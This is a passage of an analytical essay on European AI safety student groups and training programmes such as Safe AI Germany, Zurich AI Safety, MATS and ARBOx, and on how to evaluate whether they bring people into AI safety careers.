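A new group in a medium-sized university town might find five interested students but nobody qualified to lead a discussion. AI Safety Collab, the shared introductory course that ENAIS coordinates, makes such a group viable because ENAIS trains facilitators and handles most of the administration.

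Groups were pooling their teaching in this way by 2024. That spring, AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety courses* invited people to a governance course and an alignment course that more than 20 groups were hosting together. The courses had weekly discussions, optional research projects and a single sign-up form. This may have been an early round of the Collab, though the Swedish group didn't use that name.

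The Collab's winter 2026 course ran on a shared timetable from late January to the start of March, when many German students have exams. Safe AI Germany considered offering a version with the Collab that followed German semester dates, but put it off because it did not know how much good another introductory course would do.

### Safe AI Germany

Jessica Pu Wang founded Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) in January 2026. Wang, a mathematician at RWTH Aachen University, had worked on ML4Good bootcamps and AI Safety Collab, according to Foresight Institute's *Jessica Pu Wang*. At the research group Epoch AI, Wang had also helped organize FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Kempermann joined as technical lead. Tzu Kit Chan, who had worked in operations for MATS and run Stanford's student group, became executive adviser.

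In its appeal for donations, SAIGE promised to move "beyond volatile student initiatives". The phrase is a little ungenerous to the groups whose work SAIGE builds on, but local organizers largely agreed with the criticism. One commented that a reading group often can't connect members to the right people or change their careers. Wang had spent a weekend in January with the organizers from Aachen and Saarland to find out what they needed.

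SAIGE's main programme is a three-month online research incubator modelled on the one in Saarland. Students and professionals work on technical or governance projects under a mentor, on dates that fit the German semester. For the first round, in spring 2026, SAIGE received 69 mentor applications and accepted 22 after its advisers reviewed the proposed projects. The number of applications is striking because SAIGE was only a few months old and Dutch organizers had struggled to find mentors in 2023. The online format probably helped, since mentors didn't have to live in Germany.

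Students who live far from any group can join the incubator. SAIGE also helps people start new groups, at first in Frankfurt, Bonn and Kassel. By the time of its launch post, Nuremberg had replaced Kassel. SAIGE hopes to later bring local leaders together every six months and take over some of their administrative work.

The separate "Pivot Track" for professionals received 43 applications within about two months of SAIGE's founding. Nearly 300 people registered for SAIGE's launch on 4 March, although it was a free one-hour video call and registering took very little commitment.

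Wang paid for all this personally at first, while Kempermann and others volunteered. SAIGE then sought donations on Manifund, a site where people fund projects directly. Manifund lowered the minimum the project had to raise from $50,000 to $5,000 at Wang's request. Wang received a 2026 fellowship from the Foresight Institute, a research nonprofit. He remained SAIGE's only full-time worker for six months, until Johannes Koch joined.

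SAIGE warned in its appeal that the project might collapse if Wang burned out, and that the incubator would waste money if its participants weren't good enough for MATS or an AI safety job and went back to ordinary technology work. Language is also a problem, because the German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety and security, and engineers tend to associate it with industrial standards or data protection. SAIGE planned to talk about reliability engineering first and then introduce the larger risks.

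However, SAIGE defines success generously, counting unpaid work such as giving educational talks as well as permanent jobs and MATS fellowships. A programme could do well by that measure while moving few people into full-time work.

SAIGE has also taken on larger events. It planned the *2026 European Frontier AI Safety Day* with the Foresight Institute for about 230 people. The event was to combine policy talks with a display of the incubator's projects. Wang also wants to add a residential fellowship in Berlin.

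### Zurich

Zurich AI Safety (ZAIS) started as a reading group called Zurich AI Alignment and has organized talks, courses and social events since 2022. It recruits at ETH Zurich, the city's technical university, and the University of Zurich, but is also open to people working at Google and other companies. ZAIS has not said who founded it, and the public record doesn't show that ETH students did.

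Beginners can take the AI Safety Fundamentals course or come to AI Futures, a series of talks that has attracted up to 40 new people at a time. Zurich AI Safety's Paper Reading Group is more demanding and recommends that participants have some machine learning experience and have finished the course or something similar. Sixteen people attended a 2026 session on Anthropic's report about the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. Zurich AI Safety also planned a community retreat for July 2026 at a youth hostel on the lake.

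The group's largest event was the Zurich AI Safety Day on 27 September 2025, which ZAIS hosted with BlueDot Impact. Over 350 people applied and about 200 attended. BlueDot Impact's *Zurich AI Safety Day* advertised talks on alignment and governance and a fair where organizations such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, would be recruiting. The event let students in Zurich meet employers they would otherwise have had to travel to London or California to meet.

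Santos, Wenk and Widmann (2026) report in *Save the date* that participants rated the day 4.6 out of 5 on average and that 80% left with concrete next steps. People can easily name next steps right after a good conference, so a survey some months later would be more informative. The three announced a successor, the Swiss AI Safety Days, planned for 7 and 8 November 2026 at ETH with more than 300 participants, and promised more organizers and a longer planning period than in 2025. Marius Wenk has a master's degree in physics from ETH and came to AI safety projects after graduating, partly through an internship at EA Switzerland, according to Wenk's CV.

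EA Switzerland also helped ZAIS try to hire staff. In 2025 Marcel Steimke, EA Switzerland's community manager, posted a call for one or two directors of ZAIS. The group was run entirely by volunteers and had no money to pay a director, so it asked people to express interest while it looked for funding. It hoped to pay between 65,000 and 85,000 Swiss francs a year and to help start student groups elsewhere in Switzerland.

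By early 2026, ZAIS had seven volunteers and enough money to hire a full-time director. It advertised the job at 75,000 francs a year, starting in May. The director would give students and experienced professionals individual career advice, refer them to programmes such as MATS and ERA, and make sure that volunteers did what they had agreed to do. A main reason to pay someone is that an employee can keep a talk series going when volunteers have exams.

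The contract was for 14 months, so a director who started on time would have to find the next round of funding before July 2027, while also preparing for the AI summit in Geneva that year. Because of work-permit rules, ZAIS could consider only Swiss, EU and EFTA citizens and people who already had a permit. Applications closed on 22 March. Public sources don't show who got the job, or whether anyone started in May.

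## Do the groups bring people into AI safety work?

Student groups often point to what former members went on to do. Durham AISI, for example, says its members have "participated in MATS" and published at leading AI and law conferences. MATS is very selective, so at least some of those members were strong applicants, but this doesn't show that the group had an arrangement with MATS or that they got in because of the group.

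### Ties to MATS and other programmes

Many groups borrow teaching material. ARBOx uses a shortened ARENA syllabus. It also took ideas from CaMLAB, a similar bootcamp, according to OAISI's announcement of the first round. Borrowing this material didn't require a partnership. ARENA expects anyone running an independent version to credit it and make clear that the course is unofficial, according to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a forum post by a former teaching assistant on both bootcamps.

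The post's author is now a research manager at MATS, so the programmes also share people. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub said in 2025 that MARS, its research programme, had had mentors from Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind. Redwood has also taken MATS fellows. A student who does well on MARS may therefore get to know researchers whose opinion matters elsewhere.

Some groups have formal arrangements, mainly with organizations that support them, such as ENAIS and Kairos, which also runs SPAR. No European student group appears to have announced a formal partnership with MATS, such as reserved places or joint admissions. MATS has aimed some of its advertising at student groups, but this is ordinary recruitment. It recommends SPAR to applicants for research experience and ARENA or ML4Good for technical skills, so a group can help just by telling members about these programmes.

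### How people reach MATS

In one application round, personal recommendations brought MATS the most applicants, followed by posts on X, AI Safety Fundamentals courses, the forum LessWrong, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and, in sixth place, AI safety student groups. This ranking may understate the groups' role, because many of them teach the Fundamentals course and a personal recommendation can come from a fellow member. But it covers only how applicants heard about MATS, and many of them may have become interested in AI safety long before that.

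MATS is also less of a student programme than the groups' publicity might suggest. MATS reported that 48% of its 63 participants in winter 2023–24 were studying for a degree. Over about four rounds, only around a fifth were undergraduates. Some of the professionals may have belonged to a group at university, but MATS's figures don't show how many.

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of application data, gives more detail, but it deserves some caution because it is not on MATS's own website. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS made about 120 offers. Among references, those from AI safety organizations were most strongly associated with selection. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that the form also asked applicants to list AI safety courses, programmes and organizations they had been involved with, and this list seemed to add little.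 If that is right, finishing a group's reading course won't help an application much by itself. A supervised project that ends in a good reference should help more.

### The 2023 career survey

The best-known evidence for student groups is a survey by Coefficient Giving. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, cite it as showing that university groups were the most common influence on the careers of people working on catastrophic risks. The survey asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their careers, without a list of options. Of 329 people, 82 (25%) named a university group, according to Bergal (2026) in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The next most common answers were 80,000 Hours (66) and effective altruism conferences (38). Six people named MATS and five named the online AI Safety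 Fundamentals course.

Chin and Rodskog report the ranking correctly but leave out Bergal's caveats. Coefficient Giving found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do this kind of recruitment. Respondents also knew the survey came from a funder of many of these programmes, which may have brought the programmes to mind. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022.

The result is mainly evidence about EA societies. Europe's AI safety groups mostly started in 2022 or later, the survey's "university group" category wasn't limited to AI safety, and Bergal thinks many more people entered the field through EA before 2023 than do now. The survey also can't be used to calculate a success rate, because it covered people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to, and left out students who attended a group for a term and then went into other careers.

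Bergal also collected individual stories, which she says she partly cherry-picked. Neel Nanda, who now leads research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance when he was at Cambridge. He credits the EA group there with making him think he should perhaps work on these problems. But he had been reading about EA since he was 14 and had attended a related summer camp before university. Catherine Brewer, who led Oxford's first AI safety group, guessed that they took the subject seriously about six months sooner because of friends in Oxford. Someone in the EA group then told Brewer to apply for what became the ERA fellowship. Both stories make it plausible that a group matters, even for someone who might eventually have entered the field anyway.

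### What the groups' own programmes report

The fullest figures on an introductory course come from AIS Collab Germany, which reported on two rounds of its shared course:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 118 | 83 |
| Attended at least once | 63 | 60 |
| Finished | 30 | 38 |
| Projects submitted | Fewer than 5 | 2 |
| Survey replies | About 18 | About 8 |
| Planned to pursue AI safety | About 25% | About 25% |
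| Would not have engaged without the course | About 50% | About 25% |

About half of those who attended stayed engaged throughout, which is respectable for a free course. The career figures are much weaker. The survey response rates were about 29% and 13%, so a quarter of respondents means four or five people in the first round and two in the second, or six or seven of the 123 who attended. Others may have had similar plans and not replied, but people who liked a course are usually more willing to fill in its survey.

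The apparent fall from 50% to 25% in the last row shouldn't worry the organizers much either, because with eight replies the difference is two people. The question was also about whether participants would have engaged with AI safety at all without the course, not whether they would have worked in it.

AIS Collab Germany put the effort of organizing the course at 9 to 10 hours per successful participant, or around 650 hours for both rounds. That is about four months of full-time work, which seems worthwhile if it produced even one additional good researcher. The organizers recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would show whether participants had acted on their plans, though three months is short for a career change.

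Past participants in the MARS research programme have published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, the language technology conference EMNLP, and ControlConf, a conference on AI control. This shows that some teams of part-time volunteers did research that outside reviewers or organizers accepted. CAISH did not say how many papers they published, how many teams produced nothing, or whether any of the papers appeared at workshops, where acceptance is usually easier.

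OAISI lists ARBOx alumni who joined MATS or LASR Labs, started doctorates, or became researchers and engineers at organizations such as Anthropic, EleutherAI and Redwood. It gives no numbers for any of these outcomes.

### Do bootcamps teach skills or send a signal?

A selective bootcamp could help someone's career even if it taught them nothing, because a place on it shows later employers that somebody has already judged the applicant to be good. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* argues that this signal is currently ARENA's biggest benefit to the field. ARENA's exercises are small and have correct answers, with tests to check them. But researchers have to decide which experiment to run and whether the result means anything, and the post argues that newcomers lack these skills.

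The post cites as evidence that many ARENA participants had already done AI safety research, so presumably they didn't need an introduction. It also cites at least four people who had gone from ARBOx, which lasts only two weeks, to selective fellowships: two at LASR Labs, one at MATS and one at Anthropic.

A member of ARENA's team replied that the four cases might equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants. The post's author then conceded that "signaling" might be the wrong word, and said they suspected the four would have had a very good chance anyway, since ARBOx and the fellowships look for similar people. I think this objection is stronger than the one about signaling, because it would apply even if nobody at MATS had heard of ARBOx.

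James Lester, then president of OAISI, answered that the signalling explanation was "at best incomplete". Lester thought much of ARBOx's value lay in giving participants confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which people rarely get from working through the material alone. Extra weeks would probably add less and less of this, which could explain how a two-week course has a good placement record. One ARENA graduate in the same discussion also valued confidence and new relationships most, but doubted that the exercises had helped their research much.

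Lester also reported survey results in which participants rated their agreement that ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills at an average of 9.15 out of 10, much higher than for statements about signalling. Those with more research experience found the course no less useful. Of 19 respondents from the second round, 14 were happy with the length and the other five wanted a longer course.

These good results make it hard to believe that participants learned nothing. They are less informative about signalling, because someone finishing a bootcamp hasn't yet seen how employers react to it. Lester acknowledged that surveys at the end of a programme can mislead and said OAISI was doing another survey after six months.

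A programme may improve both people's skills and their credentials. In a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 24 with giving them professional connections. Alumni chose whether to reply, so the survey probably overrepresents people for whom MATS went well.

Better training can enlarge the field by producing researchers who would not otherwise have been good enough, while a better signal mostly changes who gets a place. If MATS has 120 places and an ARBOx graduate takes one, another applicant misses out.

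### People who would have come anyway

Students who join an AI safety group are more likely than others at their university to be already worried about AI or good at machine learning. Both traits make them more likely to enter the field, whether or not they join a group. Competitive programmes are more selective still. OAISI says many more ARBOx applicants meet the technical requirements than it has places for, so those it picks would probably do well elsewhere.

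Suppose 60 students take a group's course and 12 of them later work in AI safety. The organizers could truthfully say that 20% of participants entered the field. But if 8 of the 12 would have done so anyway, the group brought in only 4, or about 7% of participants. The list of alumni in the field would be the same whether the group brought in all 12 or none. The group's effect could even be negative if careless teaching put some people off.

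To find out whether the groups bring people into AI safety work, organizers need to know what happens to similar people who don't take part. The clearest test would be to choose randomly among qualified applicants when there are more of them than places, then follow everyone for two or three years. In the invented example, about 8 of 60 applicants without a place would enter the field, compared with 12 of 60 with one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 500 people with a place and as many without, so several student groups would have to pool their results over several years.

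Comparing applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out is easier than a randomized trial, because it doesn't require admitting people at random. ARENA has done this but hasn't published the results. An ARENA team member said that attendance had an effect for people near the borderline, but that the signal that attending sends might explain it. The method should work fairly well where selection is imprecise, because applicants on either side of the line may be much alike. In three MATS cohorts, information from applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, according to an unsigned MATS analysis.

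Neither method suits a beginners' course that takes almost everyone. AIS Collab Germany accepted 82 of its 83 applicants in summer 2024, which left only one rejected applicant for comparison. For such courses, comparing universities would make more sense. Chin and Rodskog count groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative could choose at random which universities to approach first, then count how many students from each later apply to research programmes. Kairos or ENAIS could do the same in Europe. Comparing universities with and without existing groups would bring back the original problem, because a group usually starts where some student already cares enough to found one.
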